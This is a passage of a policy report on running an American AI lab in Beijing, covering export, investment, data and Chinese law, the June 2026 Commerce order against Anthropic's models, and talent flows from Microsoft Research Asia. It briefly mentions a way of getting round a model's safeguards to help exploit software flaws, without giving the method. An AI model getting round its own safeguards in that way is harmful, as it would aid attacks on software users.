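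Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. Even at the invented rate for the Beijing office, 999 people in 1,000 would steal nothing in a given year. A rule against Chinese citizens would not have covered Alfozan, and it would miss an applicant with a false passport. An undisclosed second job and repeated uploads of confidential files to a personal account were much better warning signs in Ding's case. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers wanted tighter controls on employee access, which a company can apply to everyone.

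That leaves some room to ask about personal circumstances. A company could ask every employee with access to weights to report foreign job offers, official approaches and threats to relatives, and could offer help to anyone who comes forward. This would protect a Chinese researcher under pressure better than a ban would, because someone who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat has good reason to keep quiet. But it depends on employees being able to report safely, which they probably can in Vancouver. In Beijing, the people making the threat may also have told them that reporting it is a crime.

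## Whether such an office can obey export, investment and data law

Even if a company trusts every researcher in its Beijing lab, American law limits the technology it can send them, the computing power they can use, the projects it can fund and the personal data they can open, while Chinese law limits what the lab can send back. Most of these rules date from after 2020, more than twenty years after Microsoft opened its Beijing lab.

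### How American export law reaches an office abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. The regulations apply to several kinds of transfer, and a single research project can involve all of them.

If a company sends a controlled chip design from Redmond to its Beijing lab, that is an export, and if it shows the design to a Chinese citizen in Seattle, that is a deemed export to China. If the Beijing lab forwards the design to Singapore, that is a re-export. If the lab shows it to a South Korean colleague in Beijing, that is a deemed re-export to South Korea. If the lab passes it to a professor at Tsinghua University, that is an in-country transfer, a change of user or use within one foreign country.

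Any of these may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Items that fall under the regulations but aren't on BIS's list of controlled items are classed as EAR99, and a company can usually send them to China without a licence. The main exceptions are forbidden recipients and uses, such as Chinese military intelligence.

Someone in Beijing who uses a password to open controlled files on a Redmond server needs the same authorisation as if the company had sent them the files. Storing files abroad with end-to-end encryption doesn't count as an export unless the company deliberately stores them in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

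American rules can also apply to research that began in China. If the Beijing lab combines controlled American technology with its own and sends the result to another country, that export is generally exempt only if the American part makes up 25 percent or less of the result's value. The company must file a one-time report with BIS before relying on this exemption.

### The exemption for published research

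Much of what Microsoft's Beijing lab has done falls outside these controls, because the regulations exclude publicly available technology. They also exclude drafts that researchers send to co-authors or reviewers intending to publish them. Researchers in Redmond and Beijing can therefore write a paper together without a licence, although Senator Hawley's bill would forbid it.

A related exclusion covers the results of "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which the researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A company may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent without losing the exclusion. But under BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a result becomes subject to the regulations once the company decides to keep it secret. The exclusion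 also doesn't cover secret tools that the company gives its researchers for the work.

A lab that publishes nearly everything is in a fairly simple legal position, but if it starts keeping its best training methods secret, its most commercially important work no longer qualifies for the exclusion for published research.

### The brief control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting chip exports, it added the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to the control list, under the number 4E091. It exempted weights that anyone could download. BIS would have refused licences for China by default, so the rule would largely have prevented an American company from keeping such weights in Beijing.

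On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as rescinding the rule, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not remove most of the rule, including the listing for weights, until 19 November 2026. The control on frontier weights therefore stayed in American regulations for about eighteen months after the government said it would not enforce it.

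Now that the listing is gone, a closed model's weights are probably EAR99. If so, an American company could send them to its own lab in Beijing without a licence, provided it knew of no forbidden recipient or use. But a company would be unwise to rely on this, because the government showed in June 2026 that it could impose a new control on a single model overnight.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

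The Commerce Department normally uses an is-informed letter to tell one company that it needs a licence to deal with particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, often before issuing a public rule.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was much broader. It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including their release to any foreign person anywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that these were the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group access to Mythos,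 which had some of those safeguards lifted.

The government was worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards that could help people find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

The order also covered foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. A British researcher in San Francisco would have needed a licence, while a Chinese colleague with a green card would not, because the rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

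Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because many customers connect a model to their own software through an API, and hundreds of employees in several countries may send requests through one account. Greenberg Traurig warned these customers that they might have to identify every tool that called the models and every foreign employee who could use those tools.

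On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff but left the restriction on Fable in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day.

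Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the process before a House committee in July. He said that BIS didn't need a review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, as it would for a licence application, and that another part of the Commerce Department had assessed the risk. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters. Kessler also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

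Under the same order, a company with a Beijing lab would have had to cut off that lab as well as many of the people at its headquarters. Moving a Chinese researcher from Beijing to Vancouver, or even to Seattle, would not have avoided the order.

In August the Trump administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework limits what developers may give their staff abroad.

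### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The June order rested on the assumption that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Many lawyers doubt this. Under the regulations, someone releases technology by revealing it, but a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

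BIS had also taken the opposite position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use of software or computers as not an export. Under that position, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology.

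Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this power now, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency may already have.

The government's best reply is that distillation lets a competitor extract some of what makes a model valuable from its answers alone. The Harvard essay compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. A skilled person can do that with much effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

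That reading of the regulations is good, but it understates the practical problem, given the large-scale distillation that American agencies allege. Even so, the danger comes from a competitor making millions of requests, which is not a reason to require a Canadian lawyer to have a licence to ask one question.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item. For example, a model might explain to someone in Beijing how to produce a restricted chip. This seems plausible, but it would apply only to certain answers, while the June letter covered the models as a whole. Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for making.

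The letter's legal basis was also odd. One of the two provisions it cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Anthropic's side of the argument also has a weak point. Anthropic had published only a way to use Fable and never gave customers a copy they could pass on, so the exclusion for published software may not protect the model, although the Harvard essay suggests it might.

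Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave the court a reason not to rule on the question. The critics seem to have the better legal argument, but this doesn't help a research office much, because a company that receives such a letter has to obey it the same day and can only challenge it afterwards.

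### Computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China. The requirement depends mainly on where the chips go, so an American company also needs a licence to send them to its own lab in Beijing. The lab could avoid the requirement by using chips in another country over a network, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count that as an export.

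A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that option. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop people using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is.

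"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work count together. Centres that were already providing this much processing performance must get a licence within 90 days. The rule controls chips according to whom they will serve, and does not generally treat remote access to a computer as an export.

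How the rule treats an American company's lab in Beijing is unsettled. Microsoft is headquartered near Seattle, but its Chinese subsidiary could count as a company headquartered in China. A cautious company might keep the Beijing lab's total below the limit, which would still allow a great deal of ordinary research.

The same rule adds a requirement that makes chips harder to get in Singapore, where Microsoft Research Asia has a newer site, and in four other countries. But it exempts qualifying American companies and their subsidiaries from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. An American company therefore has a clear reason to prefer Singapore to Beijing, at least for computing power.

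### Investment in a new or larger lab

A company also invests in China when it builds or expands a lab there. Since 2 January 2025, a Treasury Department rule has restricted American investment in Chinese organisations that develop certain AI systems, chips or quantum technology. The rule covers share purchases, new sites in China and the expansion of existing businesses there into restricted work. An American company's Chinese subsidiary counts as a Chinese organisation under the rule.

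For AI, the rule bans investment in systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. For other systems, the main test is how much computing power goes into training. An investor must notify the Treasury if the organisation develops a model trained with more than 10²³ operations, and may not invest at all above 10²⁵. The ban starts at 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

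A lab could stay within the new limit on remote computing and still have to report a fairly small model to the Treasury. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them would pass the notification threshold in about four days and the ban threshold in a little over a year.

The rule has an exception for transfers within a company. A parent may keep funding its subsidiary's unrestricted work, and may maintain restricted work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025, so an existing lab doesn't have to close immediately. The exception doesn't let the parent fund a new kind of restricted work. It's less clear whether a lab that trained a modest language model in 2024 could train a much larger one today as part of the same activity.

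If Microsoft headquarters pays for a joint project's training run and researchers in Beijing redesign part of the model, the Chinese subsidiary may be "developing" the model even though the chips are in the United States. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its Beijing staff off its largest models. Microsoft reportedly excluded its Beijing staff from early work on GPT-4, which would have avoided it.

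Congress wrote outbound investment controls into statute in December 2025, in the same defence law that barred staff in China from the Pentagon's cloud. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The existing rule rested on presidential emergency powers, so a later president could have withdrawn it fairly easily, but ending the controls would now be harder.

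### American personal data

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts who can see large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It covers employment as well as data sales. An American company may not let someone who lives mainly in China work with such data unless the company follows federal security requirements, which generally means keeping the employee from seeing the data in a form that could identify people.

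The limits start at 100 Americans for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule still applies if the names are removed. A researcher in Beijing who studied how a chatbot answers medical questions would therefore need synthetic conversations, or carefully processed real ones, once the records covered more than 10,000 Americans.

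The rule exempts data shared within a company for routine administration, such as payroll, but research is unlikely to qualify. The rule can also apply to a model itself. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a company breaks the rule by knowingly selling Chinese customers access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health records in its training data.

Unlike the deemed-export rule, the data rule depends mostly on where someone lives and who employs them. It treats a Chinese citizen working for Microsoft in Seattle as a US person. A Chinese citizen who moves from Beijing to Vancouver and works for Microsoft's Canadian business would normally fall outside the restriction too. This is one of the clearest legal advantages of moving staff out of China.

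### Chinese law

Under BIS's regulations, obeying American export law doesn't excuse a company from obeying the law of the country where its office is, or vice versa. A lab can usually satisfy both governments by sending less in each direction. Conflicts arise when an American rule requires something that a Chinese rule forbids.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If BIS wanted the Beijing lab's access logs for an investigation, the company might have to choose between an American penalty and a Chinese fine, which can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000). It can reduce this risk by recording access on US servers from the start, so that the logs are never only in China.

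A company must pass a government security assessment before exporting certain data from China. This applies to "important data", a category that officials define sector by sector, to personal information about more than a million people, and to sensitive personal information, such as medical records, about 10,000 or more. China relaxed these rules in March 2024, and a lab that works on mathematics or publicly available text will rarely reach the limits, though one that collects recordings of Chinese speakers might. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026) reported that pressure from both governments' data rules has also affected Microsoft's cloud staff in China.

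The counter-espionage law is harder to plan for. Since July 2023 it has covered state secrets and also documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define precisely. American rules encourage companies to find out whether a partner or recruit has links to the Chinese military. Someone in Beijing who investigates this thoroughly could be collecting the kind of information the counter-espionage law protects. A company can do some of these checks from abroad using public sources, but it learns less that way.

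China also controls exports of its own technology. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, speech synthesis and some forms of speech recognition to its restricted list. Speech was one of the first subjects Microsoft's Beijing lab worked on. Chinese regulations treat transferring technology abroad through investment or technical cooperation as an export, so the lab could need a Chinese licence to send a restricted method to its own headquarters.

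China's export rules could make it harder to move a whole team out of the country, because the team would want to take its code. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with export and investment rules. A company that relocated its Beijing researchers could face similar questions about work they had done in China.

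China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" that foreign countries impose on Chinese citizens or organisations. An employee in Beijing who lost access to a model because of an American nationality rule might sue under it, though no such case against an AI lab is publicly known. An employer could lower the risk by basing access on which office employees work in rather than on their citizenship, but the June 2026 letter did not allow this.

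### Three researchers

Suppose an American company employs three Chinese citizens. One works at its Beijing subsidiary, one is in Seattle on a work visa without a green card, and one is in Vancouver without Canadian permanent residence. None has links to the Chinese military, and the company has received no is-informed letter about the model. The table gives the position under American law in December 2026.

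| What the researcher wants to do | Beijing | Seattle | Vancouver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public paper | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use a closed model over a network | No licence on BIS's traditional view. **Unsettled** since June 2026 | The same. **Unsettled** | The same. **Unsettled** |
| Copy the model's weights | An export to China. Probably no licence since the listing ended, but **unsettled** | Probably a deemed export to China, with no licence at present. **Unsettled** | An export to Canada and probably a deemed re-export to China, with no licence at present. **Unsettled** |
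| Train a model on controlled chips | Chips in Beijing need a licence. Remote use of a large cluster is **unsettled**. The investment rule bans new projects above 10²⁵ operations | Allowed on chips in the United States | Allowed on chips that the company lawfully has in Canada or the United States |

The law on weights is unsettled partly because their legal classification is uncertain. The 2025 listing treated them as technology, and according to the Harvard essay, giving someone direct access to them is probably a release. If a court instead treated them like object code, giving them to the researcher in Seattle would not be a deemed export, though sending them to Beijing would still be an ordinary export.

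A letter like the one in June would change the table's answers within a day. All three researchers would need a licence to use the model, and so would their French and Indian colleagues. If BIS restored the 2025 listing, providing the weights in Beijing or Seattle would require a licence, and the researcher in Vancouver would have to meet further conditions. The answers on network access would stay the same, because that listing covered only weights.

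Immigration status can also change how the rules treat the two researchers outside China. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed-export rule would stop applying to the Seattle researcher once they got a green card or asylum. If someone is a citizen of one foreign country and a permanent resident of another, BIS generally goes by the more recent status. A release to the Vancouver researcher would therefore count as a release to Canada, not China, if they became a Canadian permanent resident.

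Until then, the regulations allow the Vancouver researcher to be cleared for technology that needs a licence for China. The Canadian office must have permission to hold the technology, and the researcher must be a regular employee. The office must also take steps to prevent diversion, such as screening the employee for "substantive contacts" with China and other embargoed countries. These contacts include regular travel, business relationships and continuing contact with people from those countries. BIS presumes that an employee who has them is a risk.

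This causes difficulty for a company that moves part of a team. A researcher who moved to Vancouver but still spoke every day to former colleagues in the Beijing lab would probably have substantive contacts with China because of the job. Other routes, such as a Canadian government security clearance, take time and are not open to everyone. The company would find it easier to clear the people it had moved if it closed the Beijing office or kept the two teams apart.

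### Where compliance is possible, costly or impossible

An office in Beijing that does open research can obey both countries' laws at a reasonable cost. Its staff can read and write papers, use models that anyone can download, and run moderate computing jobs on lawful chips. Most of this work doesn't require American medical records or a secret training method. Microsoft's lab did similar work for most of its history, which is a point in favour of keeping such an office under restrictions.

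Compliance costs more once the lab works closely with headquarters on commercial AI, because the company then has to sort files by legal status, track employees' residence and citizenship, measure how much computing power each project uses, and filter personal data. A company the size of Microsoft can afford this, but Amazon's small Shanghai institute might have found it hard to justify. The larger problem is uncertainty, because the rules on weights and access have changed several times since January 2025 and a private letter can change them again.

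It would be almost impossible for a lab to develop a new frontier model in Beijing and comply with these laws. The lab would need export licences for more chips than the US government is likely to approve, and American investors could not fund the project once they knew that training would exceed 10²⁵ operations. A BIS licence would not lift the investment ban, which the Treasury administers. Moving the researchers to Vancouver would solve both problems, but another order based on nationality would remain a risk.

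## Who gained the knowledge and the people

Knowledge left Microsoft Research Asia, the lab for which there is by far the most evidence, mainly through published papers and researchers changing jobs. Export law mostly doesn't restrict the former and rarely prevents the latter. Every competitor could read the papers as soon as they were published. Researchers who left each joined a single employer, in many cases a Chinese one.

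### The residual network

The lab's most influential result is ResNet, short for "residual network", the method in Sheehan's case study. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Adding layers made ordinary networks less accurate. One with 34 layers misclassified 28.54 percent of a set of test images, compared with 27.94 percent for one with 18 layers. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, so the problem wasn't that it had memorised them. Settings at least as good as the shallower network's had to exist, because the extra layers could simply pass on their input unchanged, but the training process was failing to find them.

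The team changed what each block of layers has to learn. In an ordinary network, a block that receives an input x and should ideally produce H(x) has to learn all of H(x). In a residual network, a shortcut carries x around the block and adds it back at the end, so the block learns only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and outputs F(x) + x. When the ideal output is x itself, training only has to push F(x) to zero, which is easier than training several layers to copy their input. These simple shortcuts need no extra parameters, and they cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.03 percent. The team then trained a 152-layer network.

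Almost everyone in AI now uses the idea. *Kaiming He 何恺明*, the lead author's personal web page, lists uses including the Transformer (the type of network behind ChatGPT), the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI built ChatGPT, and Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold, so American and British developers gained at least as much from this Beijing paper as Chinese ones did. An analysis by the journal Nature found that it was the most cited paper published this century, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, as Bela reported in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*.

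Somebody else would probably have found a similar method before long. Kaiming He and his colleagues cited "highway networks", which another team was developing at about the same time. Those networks also had shortcuts, but with adjustable gates that could close them, and they had not become more accurate at depths of over 100 layers. The Beijing lab may therefore have brought the method forward by only a year or two.

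Other companies also built popular products on ideas that the lab had explored early. In *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet*, a Chinese magazine profile (Wang, 2016), Kai-Fu Lee recalled the lab's early speech recognition and its software for predicting the next word a person would type. He cited Apple's Siri and a typing tool from the Chinese company Sogou as later examples. He was claiming foresight and did not say that either company had copied Microsoft.

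### Who came to the lab and where they went

In its first years the lab drew scientists out of the United States. Nearly 20 had returned to China by its first anniversary in 1999, according to Wang. Zhang Yaqin, who had lived abroad for 13 years, left a research laboratory in New Jersey. Zhang Hongjiang left Hewlett-Packard in California and told his parents that the family would go back in two years, but in 2016 he was still in China, running the software company Kingsoft. ITIF argues that American employers are an "offramp" for Chinese engineers, which may be true of later years but not of the lab's first ones.

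The returning scientists then trained local graduates. Before 2000, Chinese scholars published fewer than 15 papers a year at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, or less than 0.5 percent of the total. In 2025, 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that the ACM published had a lead contact based in China, double the 2020 share, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A lab of a few hundred people can't have produced most of that growth. But in its own account of the lab's first twenty years, Microsoft credits the lab with helping to show "that first-class research can be done right here in China".

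By 2016 more than 500 former members of the lab worked at large Chinese technology companies and more than 100 taught at leading Chinese universities, according to Wang. They included the presidents of Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi, and Wang Jian, known as the father of Alibaba's cloud business. The Dispatch reported that others later became Alibaba's head of technology and a vice president at ByteDance's AI lab. Gasgoo's *Former manager of Microsoft Research Asia said to lead Baidu auto team* reported that Wang Jingdong, a senior computer vision researcher, had also gone to Baidu.

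Former lab staff now hold senior posts at the facial recognition company SenseTime and at DeepSeek, according to The Standard. Jiang Daxin worked at the lab for more than 16 years before co-founding StepFun in 2023, according to The Wire China's *China's AI Industry*. StepFun, which builds large models, is one of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September. Yin Qi, a co-founder of SenseTime's rival Megvii, worked on facial recognition at the lab as an intern while he was a student at Tsinghua, according to KrASIA's *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus*.

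Lists like this exaggerate the lab's influence. They treat a student intern the same as someone who stayed for 16 years, and they credit Microsoft with the success of people it hired because they were already outstanding. The residual network paper had four authors, all of whom took their first degrees at mainland Chinese universities. Two of them, Shaoqing Ren and Xiangyu Zhang, were interns at the time, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). Both earned doctorates through programs that their universities ran jointly with the lab, according to Future Science Prize's *2023 The Mathematics and Computer Science Prize Laureate*. China therefore paid for much of the training that Microsoft benefited from, and Microsoft then added to that training.

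### What a paper leaves out

The residual network team illustrates the difference between published knowledge, which every company could read, and the skill that people take with them. Jian Sun, who had been at the lab since 2003, became Megvii's chief scientist in July 2016, and by 2023 Xiangyu Zhang was leading a research group there, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *2 XJTU alumni awarded 2023 Future Science Prize* (2023). Kaiming He also left in 2016 to join Facebook, and now works at MIT and part-time at Google DeepMind.

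A paper describes the method that worked but usually leaves out most of the failed attempts, and readers can't learn from it which problem to try next or how to run a team. Megvii hired two people who had this knowledge from working on one of the decade's most influential methods, and Facebook hired one. Other readers of the paper lacked that knowledge, though nobody has measured how much it was worth to the two companies.

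The lab's published results therefore gave China no special advantage over other countries, but China probably gained more from the lab's people than the United States did. By 2016, hundreds of former members were working in China, and they had learned how to run a research group as well as how to do research. In return, Microsoft gained many years of their work and the product improvements described earlier. That was a reasonable exchange for the company, but whether it was also reasonable for the United States depends on what these people would have done otherwise.

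### Papers with a military university

*Microsoft's work with Chinese military university raises eyebrows*, an Agence France-Presse report of April 2019, found that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab had co-authored at least three published papers in the previous year with scholars from the National University of Defense Technology. The Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces, oversees the university. The subjects included face analysis and machine reading, in which software answers questions about a text. According to The Dispatch, one paper concerned new ways of tracking people by analysing their faces.

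Microsoft replied that the research "fully complies with US and local laws" and that it publishes such work so that everyone can benefit, the South China Morning Post reported. Because the work was published, the military university got no secret results. But its scholars also gained experience that isn't in the papers by working with some of the best AI researchers in the country. Microsoft seems to have accepted some of the criticism, because by January 2024 it was saying that it barred the lab from working with military-affiliated universities.

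These papers support Dunford's 2019 warning about American AI research in China better than anything he said about Google, because they name the people and the subjects. However, they do not show that the armed forces used the results.

### The face dataset

A Microsoft collection of face photographs that critics often mention alongside the military papers has no clear connection to the Beijing lab. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the researchers' affiliation only as Microsoft Research. They released 10 million images so that others could compare how well different programs recognised celebrities. Microsoft had taken the pictures from the web without asking the people in them, and some were journalists and others who were not really celebrities.

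Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, traced the dataset's use through citations in AI papers. The users included IBM, Nvidia, Panasonic and Hitachi as well as Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. SenseTime and Megvii also supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the government was tracking and detaining Uyghurs. The citations show that the companies' researchers worked with the pictures, but not that a camera system in Xinjiang depended on them.

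Microsoft deleted the dataset in 2019, days after the Financial Times reported on its use. The company said the site "was intended for academic purposes" and that the employee who ran it had left. The deletion made little difference because other people already had copies and were sharing them online.

As with the lab's published papers, closing the Beijing office would not have kept these pictures from Megvii.

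### Who agreed to move

Microsoft can't take back research it has published, but it can ask researchers to move, and it has tried this at least twice. In 2023 it began applying for visas to move some of its top AI researchers from Beijing to a new lab in Vancouver, TechNode reported, citing the Financial Times. The plan covered 20 to 40 people, according to reports at the time, perhaps a tenth of the Beijing lab's researchers. Microsoft said the Vancouver lab would belong to the same organisation as the Beijing one and would also take staff from its labs elsewhere.

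Microsoft made a second, much larger attempt in 2024. It offered 1,000 top engineers in China a move to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, two people told Reuters, according to The Standard. Reports at the time put the number of offers at 700 to 800, which may cover a different group or date. If a third accepted, that would be about 330 people out of 1,000, or about 250 out of 700 to 800. Microsoft confirmed the offers but gave no numbers.

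Many senior engineers instead went to Chinese universities and technology companies. The same people said the engineers could do top-level research there and stay near their families. Tie-Yan Liu, formerly an assistant managing director of the Beijing lab, is now president of Zhongguancun Academy, also in Beijing. By 2024, someone who wanted to do leading AI research in China had many alternatives to Microsoft, whereas a decade earlier there had been few.

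The one-third figure is the best evidence available on relocation, but it applies only loosely to the research lab. Most of the offers went to people outside the lab, who could keep their jobs if they refused. Some who stayed might have moved if Microsoft had been about to close their office, but anyone whom Chinese companies were eager to hire had little to fear from a closure. In a forced move, more than a third would likely accept, though probably not nearly all.

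The lab opened its newer sites in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore after the United States began restricting AI exports. Microsoft gives no staff numbers for them, so it's unclear how many of their researchers came from Beijing. In its first year the Singapore lab built partnerships with government, universities and industry, according to Microsoft Research's *One year in* (2026). This is close to what the company set out to do in Beijing in 1998, but with a friendly government. The new sites may therefore be more useful for recruiting new researchers than for relocating those from Beijing.

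### What closing the office does if most people stay

If Microsoft closed its Beijing lab and two thirds of the researchers stayed in China, Chinese employers could hire most of them at once. But Chinese employers also hire from the lab while it is open. Microsoft's operations in China lost roughly 17 percent of their staff a year in the mid-2010s, and Alain Crozier, who ran them until 2021, told Reuters that the company later cut this to below 10 percent. Two thirds of any group of employees would be gone in about six years at 17 percent, and in a little over ten years at 10 percent.

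Suppose the lab has 250 researchers, a tenth leave each year and the lab replaces them, and everyone who leaves joins a Chinese employer. This is a simplification, since some go abroad.

| Years from now | Researchers released if the lab stays open | Researchers released if it closes today and a third move abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 167 |
| 5 | 125 | 167 |
| 7 | 175 | 167 |
| 10 | 250 | 167 |

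On these figures, closing the lab gives Chinese companies more trained people for the first six years and fewer after that. Supporters of the lab therefore can't assume that its staff will stay permanently out of competitors' reach. Those who want to close it have to accept an immediate loss for a benefit that arrives in the 2030s, when the skills may be out of date.

The table also leaves out the graduates the lab would no longer hire if it closed. Some would go abroad, but most would probably start at a Chinese company without first spending several years at Microsoft. Closing the lab would reduce what China gets from them if those years add a great deal to their skill. But as Chinese AI has improved, it has become more plausible that Chinese companies train people just as well. In that case, keeping the lab open at least gives Microsoft the use of their work for a while.

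### Where Chinese AI researchers work now

Researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who were at American institutions in 2019. All had contributed to papers in a random sample of 175 from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

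The method classified employers by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab would count as working at an American institution. Some of the 87 counted as still at an American institution could therefore be living in China. The number is probably small, because 40 of them are professors at American universities.

The ten who left for China included two company founders and two leaders at large technology firms. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. An American university can therefore train the founder of a Chinese competitor, just as an American lab in Beijing can.

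In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart identified 356 authors of DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. That share is bound to be high because the study began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company.

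| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in 2019 | 87 percent were still at American institutions in 2025 |
| Microsoft engineers in China who received a relocation offer in 2024 | About two thirds declined |
| DeepSeek authors with careers in more than one country | 70.3 percent ended up in China |

A simple explanation for the first two results is that most people stay where they have already built a life. If so, a government or company that wants Chinese researchers abroad should recruit them as students, before they have a senior job and a family in Beijing, because an offer to move a whole lab comes too late for many of them.

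Fewer students may now be willing to leave China. Chinese institutions' share of authors in the NeurIPS samples rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Meanwhile, American employers grew more dependent on people from China. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 27 percent of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022. The 2022 figure is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

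DeepSeek's record also suggests that a foreign lab matters less to China than it once did. In 1998 the country had few people who could teach a graduate to do world-class AI research, and Microsoft brought in nearly 20. Today, more than half of the traceable authors at DeepSeek, one of China's best AI companies, have never been affiliated with an institution abroad. Some of them may have worked at Microsoft's lab, if the study classed a job there as Chinese rather than American, but Chinese universities and companies can clearly train most of the people they need.

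### Chinese limits on travel

The Chinese government may also stop researchers from leaving. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). In March 2025 the government had reportedly only advised AI executives against visiting the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*).

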